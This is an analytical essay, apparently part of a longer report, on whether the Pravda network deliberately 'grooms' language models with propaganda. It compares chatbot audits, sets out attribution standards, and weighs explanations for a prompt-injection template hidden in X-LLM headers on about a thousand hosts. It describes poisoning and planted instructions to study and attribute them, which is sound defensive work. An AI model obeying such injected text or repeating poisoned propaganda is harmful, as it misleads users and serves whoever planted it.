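GlassWorm, which the company Koi Security reported in October 2025, would still look suspicious after the first four checks. Attackers had put malicious code into extensions for programmers' text editors and written it in invisible variation selectors, which looked like blank space to anyone reviewing the file. Those characters have no ordinary use in such numbers. They decoded to a working program that stole passwords and targeted cryptocurrency wallets, and the attackers used the stolen accounts to infect more extensions. The invisible characters alone could not have established a harmful purpose, but the program's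 behaviour did. It targeted programmers and their accounts, so it was not an attack on an AI model.

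## The Pravda network and the claim of "LLM grooming"

Researchers learned GlassWorm's purpose by decoding its hidden program and seeing what it stole, but the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, has no such program to decode. Since early 2025, many researchers and journalists have accused its operators of "LLM grooming", which means publishing propaganda so that language models will absorb or cite it.

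The accusation combines three separate questions: whether the operators mean to reach AI models, whether their articles do reach them, and whether the articles change the models' answers. A citation doesn't prove intent, because a chatbot can cite a site whose owner has never thought about chatbots. A weak effect doesn't disprove intent either, since an owner can try to influence chatbots and fail.

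### A network older than ChatGPT

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) covers 193 sites in three groups. The oldest group dates back to 2013 and has 147 sites, which publish local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites, created between April and December 2022, are aimed at Russian speakers in Ukraine. The last five, which have "pravda" (Russian for "truth") in their names, started publishing in 2023 in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

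The sites produce no original content. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, then translates them where necessary, often badly. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months.

VIGINUM thought the main objective was to present Russia's invasion favourably and denigrate Ukraine. It did not list influencing AI among the aims. In a second part of the report two days later, VIGINUM named TigerWeb, a web design company in Russian-occupied Crimea, as central to building and running the sites. TigerWeb sells search engine optimisation, and its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, has run news sites since at least 2013. VIGINUM suspected TigerWeb was working for someone else but could not identify the client.

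Within weeks of the network's exposure, EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) reported that it had expanded significantly. By early 2025 the network had 97 Pravda sites, including some for African and Asian countries, one about NATO and one about Emmanuel Macron.

### From a suspicion to a headline

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit that studies disinformation, introduced the term "LLM grooming" on 26 February 2025. Its researchers noticed that the Pravda network's sites published huge amounts, were awkward to use and had hardly any readers. They judged that the most likely intended audience was automated, and wrote that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models. Their report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), doesn't include any chatbot tests.

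They considered two other aims and said the operators could have all three at once. The operators might want to saturate the internet so that more people see their stories and more sites, such as Wikipedia, link to them. They might also want people to see the same story in several places, because people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before. Two days earlier, DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) had described the aims as reaching a wider audience and getting around sanctions.

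On 6 March NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten chatbots. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) states that NewsGuard "has confirmed" that the network deliberately targets the data chatbots retrieve rather than human readers. But the test measured how often chatbots repeated false claims, so it could not confirm the network's purpose.

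Journalists then strengthened or changed the claim. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) repeated that the network targets chatbots instead of people. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) changed "retrieved data" to "training data", which is a different route into a model. NewsGuard had encouraged this by discussing both routes in the same report. EUvsDisinfo, the EU's project against Russian disinformation, wrote that the Kremlin "is engaging in" LLM grooming, although VIGINUM had not identified TigerWeb's client. According to UTS (2025), the Australian broadcaster ABC claimed in May 2025 that a Pravda site was trying to "poison" chatbots ahead of an election.

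The American Sunlight Project arrived at the often-quoted figure of 3.6 million articles a year by counting what ten randomly chosen sites published over 48 hours in January or February 2025, then scaling this up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied just over half of the articles in the sample. Without it, the estimate would have been about 2 million. But the sample did not include the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the true rate may have been higher than 3.6 million.

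NewsGuard presented this estimate as the number of articles published in 2024, and wrote that they "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". In its own test, chatbots cited 92 of them. Pulse Z reports a different estimate for 2024, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), of about 6,000 articles a day, which would be about 2.2 million for the year.

### Four kinds of evidence for intent

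The volume of articles first made people suspicious. Someone trying to get into training data might publish thousands a day, but so would a search engine spammer, and Shevchenko was mass-producing sites long before ChatGPT. VIGINUM found that he registered 25 sites on one day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and another 30 within a few minutes in November 2018. These habits suggest that mass production is TigerWeb's normal way of working. Copying an article many times also isn't an obviously good way to get it into training data, since developers often remove duplicates. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged that it didn't know whether they would do so here.

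The second argument is about timing. The American Sunlight Project dates the Pravda sites to February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. VIGINUM's records show that only the German domain dates from February, and it stayed inactive until June, when the operators registered the other four. The sites also closely resemble in design the 41 sites for Ukraine, which began to appear in April 2022, before ChatGPT. The war and the sanctions on Russian state media explain the timing at least as well as ChatGPT's release does.

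The sites were also poorly built, with no search function, overlapping pictures and scrolling that sometimes failed. The American Sunlight Project contrasted them with the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, but RT has the staff and budget to run a proper news site. A better comparison would be TigerWeb's older local news portals, which can't have been meant for chatbots. If those also lack a search function and scroll badly, the flaws reflect how TigerWeb builds websites. An analyst could check this in a web archive in an afternoon.

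Low readership has the same weakness as evidence. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the median Telegram channel linked to the network had eight subscribers. The operators may not have cared about human readers, but they may also have wanted readers and failed to get them, or a client may have been paying by the article. The sites do link to accounts on Telegram and X, which could attract human readers but are of little use for reaching a crawler.

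Readership was also higher at the start. VIGINUM's figures for November 2023 add up to about 154,000 visits for the five original sites, including 36,700 for pravda-en.com. NewsGuard gives that site an average of 955 monthly visitors, but the American Sunlight Project gives the same number for visits to the US site, so the figures may have been mixed up. Traffic to the old address would also be a poor measure, because the network had redirected its old addresses to new ones by then.

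The most direct evidence comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. At a roundtable there on 27 January 2025, he said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". So at least one pro-Russian propagandist was recommending the idea, and others had very likely thought of it too.

However, NewsGuard offers no evidence that Dougan runs or advises the Pravda network. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* describes his separate operation of 167 fake news sites. The Pravda sites have carried some of his false stories, but they copy from many kinds of pro-Russian sources. The roundtable also took place a year and a half after the five Pravda sites launched. Some of Dougan's remarks were about training AI models from a Russian perspective, which could mean building new models rather than corrupting existing ones.

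The operators' aims may also have changed. In March 2025 they could read that their sites had infected Western AI, and they may have liked the idea or used it to impress a client. Pulse Z reports that output reached 23,000 articles a day that May. That would fit a new interest in AI, but the network had already been growing since 2023. AI was quite plausibly one of several aims by 2025, but there is much less reason to think it was why anyone built the network.

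### NewsGuard's 450 answers

NewsGuard took 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways. One prompt was a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one came from a user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 151 (34%) repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to false stories on Pravda sites.

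One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. The article was almost certainly too recent to have been in the model's training data, so the citation is good evidence that the network's articles reach chatbots through search.

The 34% doesn't measure how often the network causes a chatbot to repeat a falsehood. At least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim didn't link to a Pravda site, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. A third of the prompts were deliberate attempts to get misinformation, and NewsGuard didn't publish separate rates for the three kinds of prompt.

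NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim but added a warning. In its June 2024 audit, which used 19 false stories from Dougan's sites, chatbots repeated the stories in 181 of 570 answers, or 32%. Excluding the 29 answers that included a disclaimer lowers the rate to 27%.

The 32% in that audit is close to the 34% for claims spread by the Pravda network, so chatbots don't seem unusually likely to repeat the network's claims. The comparison is rough because the two sets of stories overlap. A proper control would use similar false claims that the Pravda sites never published.

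### The data-void explanation

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, where reliable coverage is missing. In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a false claim.

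How often the answers cited Pravda sites depended heavily on the question. Three questions were broad, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited one. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. The other five concerned details that only pro-Kremlin sources had published, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They produced 20 citations in 160 answers.

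Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence against grooming, which they would expect to produce citations for all kinds of questions. But grooming would not necessarily do that, because a site that ranks poorly will show up first where it has little competition, whatever its owner wants. VIGINUM saw the same pattern on Google in 2023, when the French Pravda site was missing from the first results for "France Ukraine" but came top for "leader palestine syndicate". Both explanations can be true of the same article, since a data void explains how it reaches a chatbot and grooming is a reason for publishing it.

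Alyukov and colleagues also argue that someone trying to fill data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda sites copy whatever their sources publish, including stories that Western media have covered thoroughly. This is reasonable, although a network that copies everything into dozens of languages will fill many voids without choosing them. An analyst could test the argument by comparing the stories on a Pravda site with those on the Telegram channels it copies. If stories with no other coverage are more common on the site than on the channels, somebody is probably selecting them.

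The study is small, as its authors acknowledge. Asking three broad questions 32 times each reveals little about other broad questions. The subtitle attributes the citations to "information gaps, not manipulation", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

The results also show that counting links is a poor way to measure whether a chatbot repeats propaganda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations of Pravda sites but rarely supported a false claim.

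### Larger tests and other sources

Later audits looked at Russian sources more broadly and found that the Pravda network was a small part of what chatbots cite. In the ISD report *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 questions on five topics related to the war, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of the answers, but only two links went to the Pravda network. According to the report, the limited data available make it impossible to assess whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

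The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga ran a much larger test during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. Sources that a hostile state owns or influences appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of the citations to such sources. Most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions.

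The researchers found no increase before the election, which is evidence against a campaign timed to influence it, but not against one that publishes at a steady rate all year. They used Sweden, which held an election the same year, as a control, and found hostile sources in 20.9% of Russian-language answers there. Much of the Latvian figure is therefore not specific to Latvia. They attribute the pattern mainly to how AI assistants select sources in Russian, and the rest to Latvia's Russian-language media, which Russia has long tried to influence.

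Data voids don't explain these citations very well, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. One possible explanation is that a topic with good coverage in Latvian has little in Russian. Hostile sources may also be easier to access. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that quality newspapers usually charge readers or block AI crawlers, while state media are free. The answers in the Latvian study were generally factual, so citing a hostile source didn't usually mean that an answer was false.

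*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index (GDI), looked only at data voids, in this case topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Researchers collected 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

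The answers counted as "repeated" include some responsible ones. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The researchers asked Mistral the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

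The largest audit is *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026), which describes a system that automatically writes questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. Greene and Shapiro put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from propaganda, less than 10% of the answers aligned with it, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time. Some models cited Pravda sites, but they cited reliable news far more often.

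### Why the results range from 5% to 71%

| Audit | Answers | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 34% repeat the claim, sometimes with a warning |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | 13 yes-or-no questions | 5% support a false claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | Five war topics, with neutral and slanted wording | 18% cite a Russian state-attributed source |
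| GDI | 256 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 70–71% repeat the claim, sometimes while doubting it |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | The Latvian election | 4.0–34.6% cite a hostile-state source, depending on language |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | 6,000 generated questions | Under 10% align with propaganda |

These numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. Two audits count citations, and the others count what the answers claim. Even the audits that count claims use different definitions. An answer that reports a Russian claim and casts doubt on it would count as a repetition for GDI, but not as support in the study by Alyukov and colleagues.

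The wording of the question also affects the results. In ISD's test, Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. A tester who asked only malicious questions would therefore find these sources more than twice as often as one who asked only neutral questions. Language made little difference in that test, but none of its five languages was Russian. In the Latvian study, answers in Russian were almost nine times as likely to cite a hostile source as answers in Latvian.

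The rate also depends on whether a study counts chatbots or answers. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) asked five chatbots four questions containing Kremlin messages and found references to pro-Kremlin sources in the answers of four chatbots. That result can't be compared directly with 18% of answers, because one such answer is enough for a chatbot to count. If every answer had an 18% chance of containing such a source, a chatbot would have a 55% chance of citing at least one in four answers.

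Greene and Shapiro think earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they lacked scale. A small sample makes an estimate less precise, but it doesn't by itself push it upwards, and Alyukov and colleagues got one of the lowest rates with only 13 questions. The choice of questions is a better explanation. In the abstract of the underlying paper, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro also criticise earlier researchers for not explaining how they wrote their questions.

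The audits don't show how often ordinary users get propaganda, because that depends on what users ask. If one question in 1,000 concerned a data void like those in GDI's test, then even at Mistral's rate of 34%, only about one answer in 3,000 would present a contested claim as true. The one in 1,000 is hypothetical because AI companies haven't published data on how often users ask such questions. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that they publish it.

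### Would the answers change without these sites?

GDI came close to testing whether such sites change a chatbot's answers. It asked Claude the same questions with and without 191 sites blocked. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other.

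This is too few answers to rule out a moderate effect, and the list was not limited to the Pravda network. Still, the result fits the fact that the network takes its stories from other sources. A chatbot that can't read a Pravda site may find the same claim at the original publisher or in an article that quotes it. NewsGuard made the same point when it warned that blocking Pravda sites would not solve the problem.

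GDI's test concerns retrieval. It remains unknown whether the network has changed any model through training, since the evidence from Common Crawl and Llama's recitations doesn't show that a model learned from the network's articles. Openly published state media are more likely to influence models through training because there is so much more of that material. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* on how state control of the media can shape models' answers, mainly in China, which would not require a covert network.

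### Data voids made on purpose

People who take LLM grooming seriously have a good reply to the data-void explanation, since propagandists can deliberately exploit voids or create them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this can happen. Lawfare distinguishes cases where chatbots accidentally pick up widely laundered false stories from direct attempts to corrupt chatbots, and puts the Pravda network in the second group.

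The easiest way to create a void is to invent an event, because no reliable outlet will have covered it. For the first few hours or days, a search may find only the inventor's version. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accusing the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct appeared. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

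Invented investigations work in a similar way. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that a Mistral model supported a false story about Volodymyr Zelenskyy and cryptocurrency mining. The model cited a supposed months-long investigation by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the EU has sanctioned.

In both cases somebody clearly meant to deceive, but that doesn't establish that they were targeting AI. A fake video about a candidate can mislead voters directly, and having a chatbot repeat it may be a side benefit. Similarly, the Pravda network's articles could attract human readers, search engines and chatbots.

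An activity is evidence that the operators wanted to reach AI only if it helps them reach chatbots and does little to reach people or search engines. One example would be testing which articles chatbots cited and rewriting the ones they ignored. A contract or internal message that mentioned language models would be stronger evidence. VIGINUM, the American Sunlight Project and NewsGuard reported nothing of this kind.

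## Attribution standards from cyber threat intelligence

Analysts of cyberattacks rarely obtain a contract or an internal message either. Intelligence agencies and security companies have therefore set out how much evidence they want before naming an actor, and how to word a conclusion that may be wrong. Most of these rules also work for AI-related artifacts. But several are based on the premise that an attack happened, and a strange header or hidden sentence does not establish that.

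### Probability and confidence

US intelligence agencies follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The rules grew partly out of the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, which contained unexplained statements of confidence, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered reviews of how agencies express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

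The directive gives fixed meanings to words for probability.

| Wording | Alternative wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

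Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. You can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. For a bent coin you have never seen tossed, 50% may still be your best guess, but your confidence should be low. To avoid confusion, the directive bans putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

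By these definitions, when DFRLab called the Pravda network's intent to influence chatbots almost certain, it was putting the probability at 95% or more. The scale also goes no lower than 1%, so it has no term for the chance that a random web page contains an instruction to AI, which is about 8 in a million. An analyst should give a probability that low as a number.

ODNI also requires analysts to separate what they observed from what they assume and what they conclude. For a licence notice in a header, "the server sends this text" is an observation, "the site's owner wrote it" is an assumption, and "the owner wants to damage AI models" is a judgment. The analyst should explain how the judgment would be affected if the assumption is wrong, assess plausible alternatives, and list the evidence that would change their mind.

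Under the directive, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, so answering every question in a report with "we can't know" also fails the standard.

### Grading sources and claims

Many analysts grade their evidence with the Admiralty System, which gives each source a letter for reliability and each piece of information a number for credibility. In the version that Unit 42 uses, a source rated A has a history of complete reliability, and one rated E is unreliable. Information rated 1 has been independently confirmed, and information rated 5 is improbable and contradicted by other information. An analyst who has no basis for a rating uses F for the source or 6 for the information, rather than a poor rating such as E or 5.

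Unit 42 gives its own monitoring data an A by default. An internet address starts with a low credibility grade of 4, because one address can host many unrelated services and change owners quickly. The grade can improve if, for example, the address is hardcoded in malware that is actively using it.

In a report on an AI-related artifact, each claim needs its own credibility number. A security company's blog post may deserve a 1 for "this text was on the page", if someone else also saved a copy, and a 3 for "several attackers share a toolkit". A single number for the whole post would make the second claim look as credible as the first.

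Confirmation also has to be independent. Axios repeated NewsGuard's findings about the Pravda network, so both articles relied on the same test. Unit 42 tells its analysts to trace news articles back to the original technical report, which would have shown that the Axios article added no new evidence.

### From a cluster to a named actor

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) describes each event in an intrusion by four features: an adversary, a capability, the infrastructure that delivers it, and a victim. Analysts draw these as the corners of a diamond and use a known feature to find an unknown one, for instance by searching for other servers that host the same rare malware.

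In the Diamond Model, the capability for a hidden instruction is the text, the infrastructure is the server that sends it, and the victim is an AI system that reads it, or that system's user. For most instructions that researchers have found on the web, nobody has identified a victim, because nobody has seen an AI system obey them. The model also separates the operator who carries out an activity from the customer who benefits from it. VIGINUM investigated the Pravda network and identified an operator, TigerWeb, but no customer.

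The Diamond Model's first axiom is that every intrusion event has an adversary pursuing a goal. This is reasonable for break-ins, but it is a weakness when the question is whether an artifact is an attack. An analyst who applies the model to a licence notice will end up naming an adversary without having asked whether there is one.

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), treat attribution as a matter of degree and divide it into levels. The tactical level covers how an attack worked, the operational level covers what kind of operation it was, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. They also treat communicating the result as part of attribution. A report on a web artifact can have excellent tactical evidence, such as saved headers and tests on a dozen models, but no strategic evidence. The quality of the technical work can then lead readers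 to trust an unsupported claim about who was responsible or why.

*From clusters to actors*, which Wilhoit and Falcone presented to other analysts in September 2025, describes how Unit 42 applies a similar idea in stages. Analysts first group related events into an activity cluster, which usually takes at least two events and a written explanation of why the link is more than coincidence. They can promote the cluster to a temporary group if they are confident that a single actor is behind it, normally after at least six months of observation. To give the group a proper name, they need several pieces of evidence for every corner of the diamond, a known motive, and high confidence. An internal board reviews the findings.

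Attribution can take years. Unit 42 wrote about the Bookworm malware in 2015 but did not finish linking it to the group it calls Stately Taurus until 2025.

Attribution standards in cyber threat intelligence give little weight to common tools and generic infrastructure, and they require analysts to consider whether somebody planted a clue to implicate another group. A sentence that anyone can copy from a blog is also very generic, so it should count for little.

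However, the only labels for a cluster's motive are state-sponsored, criminal, mixed and unknown. None of them covers a protest, a joke or a default setting, so a harmless artifact that gets into the system would probably stay there as "unknown". This is fine for a team that tracks intruders, but an analyst reporting on an AI-related artifact needs an earlier stage at which to dismiss the case.

Influence operations have their own attribution frameworks. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (James Pamment and Victoria Smith, 2022) sorts evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual, and adds a legal and ethical assessment. Technical evidence might be a domain registration, and behavioural evidence a pattern of posting. Contextual evidence might be a match with some government's interests, which on its own shows only who might welcome the operation. The framework also distinguishes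 open sources from a company's private data and classified material.

In 2025, the EU's diplomatic service introduced a scale that classifies media channels as official state outlets, state-controlled, state-linked or merely state-aligned. A website that repeats Kremlin stories is classified as state-aligned until somebody finds a connection to the state. The classification concerns who runs the website, so showing that it targets AI requires a separate argument.

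### One template on 1,018 hosts

These standards all call for alternative explanations, and the best-known way to compare them is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour, because a lot of evidence fits almost any explanation.

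The prompt-injection study by Khodayari and colleagues is a good test case. One template, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, was on 1,018 of the study's 2,042 hosts, and a header called X-LLM was on 1,017. The total counts are just as close, at 1,023 copies of the template and 1,022 of the header, so the template is probably in that header. This is an inference, since the study doesn't match templates to headers. It also doesn't break down the header cases by purpose or by who controls the text, as trackr.live points out.

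Sewani took shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, and in one of Forcepoint's ten cases inferred a toolkit from a paragraph that the report lists on only one site. The report makes no stronger claim, and according to Help Net Security, neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. A template on a thousand hosts looks like a much better candidate for a coordinated campaign, though there are at least four possible explanations for it.

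- **Campaign:** a group arranged for these hosts to carry the text in order to disrupt AI systems.
- **Shared setup:** a plugin, a hosting company's configuration or a single operator with many machines adds the header by default.
- **Copying:** owners who dislike scrapers found the line somewhere and added it themselves.
- **Research test:** somebody put it on machines they control to find out which AI agents obey.

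The matrix scores five pieces of evidence against them.

| Evidence | Campaign | Shared setup | Copying | Research test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same template is on 1,018 hosts | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The header and the template nearly always occur together | Fits | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Headers reach a model only if a tool passes them on | Against | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
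| The text has no link or address for reporting back | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Against |
| At least 477 of the hosts also have text protecting personal data | Against | Fits | Fits | Against |
| **Total against** | **2** | **0** | **1** | **2** |

The evidence in the first row would make the headline, but it doesn't help choose between the four explanations. All four predict it about equally well, so its likelihood ratio between any two of them is about 1.

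The second row is evidence against copying because people change what they copy. The request on Bailey's page is for the word "cabbage" one hundred thousand times, but in Bell's repost of Bailey's post and in the version in the study, it is for five million. Go Make Things replaced the cabbages with a sea shanty. Two of Sewani's ten sites had requests for a poem about corn and repeated mentions of cows, although nothing proves that their owners got the idea from Bailey. If a thousand people had copied the X-LLM line by hand, you would expect some of them to have changed it.

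The third row is mild evidence against a campaign, because someone who wanted to disrupt as many AI systems as possible would do better to put the text in the page itself. But attackers can make poor choices, and a group that controlled only the server settings might have had no better option.

The fourth row compares the template with the honeypot that has AI agents report to an outside server. Most testers would learn nothing without such reporting. But a company testing its own agent could still watch what the agent does, so the absence of reporting doesn't rule out a research test.

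The 477 in the last row is calculated from the totals. The researchers found text restricting the use of personal information on 1,501 hosts, and only 1,024 hosts don't have the template, so at least 477 of the 1,501 must have it. The restriction may be part of the template or separate from it. Either way, an owner who wants to keep scrapers out would write such a restriction. A campaign or a research project could include it as a disguise, but that explanation requires an extra assumption.

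Shared setup comes out slightly ahead. Heuer recommends checking how far the result depends on a few pieces of evidence. If the match between the header and the template is a coincidence, the second and third rows no longer count. Copying and shared setup then have no marks against them, while the campaign has one and the research test still has two. So the published data make a campaign look less likely than either ordinary explanation, but don't clearly favor one of those two over the other.

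Counting marks is also crude, because evidence that is half as likely under one explanation gets the same mark as evidence that is a hundred times less likely. The matrix also has no row for base rates, so it doesn't account for the posts by Bailey and others, which show that people do copy such lines and make copying more plausible from the start.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

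It's more useful to ask what each explanation predicts about evidence nobody has collected yet.

| Check | Campaign | Shared setup | Copying | Research test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text on each host | Identical or varied on purpose | Identical | Small differences and jokes | Perhaps a different code for each host |
| Software and hosting | Mixed | One product, provider or operator in common | Mixed | A few networks that one organisation rents |
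| First appearance | In batches | After an update or a move to a new server | Spread out after a popular post | All at about the same time |
| What owners say | They didn't know, or won't answer | They didn't know, or it came with the software | "I added it" | They explain the project |

The first check is the easiest. Khodayari and colleagues have published the instructions without the addresses, so anyone can see how much the wording varies. Researchers can apply for access to the addresses, which would allow the other three checks.

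The test in the last row would probably settle the matter fastest. Suppose the analyst wrote to randomly chosen owners until 20 had replied, and none of them had added the header. If those 20 are typical, the analyst could be 95% confident that at most about 14% of all the owners added it themselves, which would rule out copying as the main explanation. Owners with something to hide are less likely to answer, though, so those who didn't reply could still have added it. An owner who didn't know about the header should also check for a break-in, since an intruder could have changed the settings.

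### Trials of the method

Heuer's method is popular, but experiments on whether it improves judgment have been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues gave professionals a complicated case to investigate. Participants with and without experience in intelligence analysis tended to favour evidence for the explanation they already believed, and the method reduced this bias only in those without experience.

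Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use analysis of competing hypotheses or not, on a task where the researchers knew the correct probabilities. Analysts trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found no statistically significant reduction in bias.

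In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful but slightly less accurate in their conclusions than those who didn't. The researchers cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts.

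A small team can do something similar. Suppose an analyst assigns probabilities of 40%, 50%, 30% and 20% to the four explanations for the template. These add up to 140%, so dividing each by 1.4 gives about 29%, 36%, 21% and 14%. If several analysts do this separately before discussing the case, the team can average their results.

Drawing up the matrix shouldn't make anyone more confident in the answer, but it is still worth doing, mainly because the analyst has to write down the ordinary explanations and the reader can see where the judgment came from.

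### Three cautionary cases

In November 2011, a water pump burned out at Curran-Gardner, a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. A technician found a login from a Russian internet address in the control system's logs. The state's intelligence centre reported that a hacker had broken in and damaged the pump, and newspapers said this might be the first foreign cyberattack on a US utility.

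The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system. The utility had asked him to look at some data while he was on a family holiday in Russia. His username was in the log next to the IP address, and he later told *Wired* that a quick phone call would have cleared everything up. The login also came five months before the pump failed, which alone should have raised doubts. Someone who finds a strange header can make a similar check by emailing the site's owner.

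In December 2016 the US government published technical indicators, including internet addresses, that it linked to Russian hacking. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, searched its computers for them and found a match on one laptop. The *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid.

The laptop wasn't connected to the grid. The newspaper later reported that an employee had set off the alert by checking a Yahoo email account, and that other organisations had seen traffic to the same address. Before the story came out, nobody had checked how often the address turned up in ordinary traffic. Many of the addresses on the list were poor evidence. Micah Lee of The Intercept found that about 42% of the list were or had been exit points for Tor, a network that lets anyone browse anonymously.

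Neither of these cases involved an attack of the kind reported. The Olympic Destroyer malware, however, was used in a real attack that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Security companies soon found similarities between it and tools from North Korea, China and Russia.

The best clue to who made the Olympic Destroyer malware pointed to North Korea. When Microsoft's tools build a program, they leave a small hidden record of which versions they used, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a program by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky then found that the record listed tools from the late 1990s, while the rest of the file had features of much newer ones. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus program to mislead investigators. In 2020 the US charged six Russian military intelligence officers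 with a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

Analysts who stopped at the match did not check whether the clue agreed with everything else in the file, or consider how easily an outsider could have copied it. Forging that record took skill, but copying another group's prompt injection takes a few seconds, so its wording should count for even less as evidence of who wrote it.

### What a technique label shows

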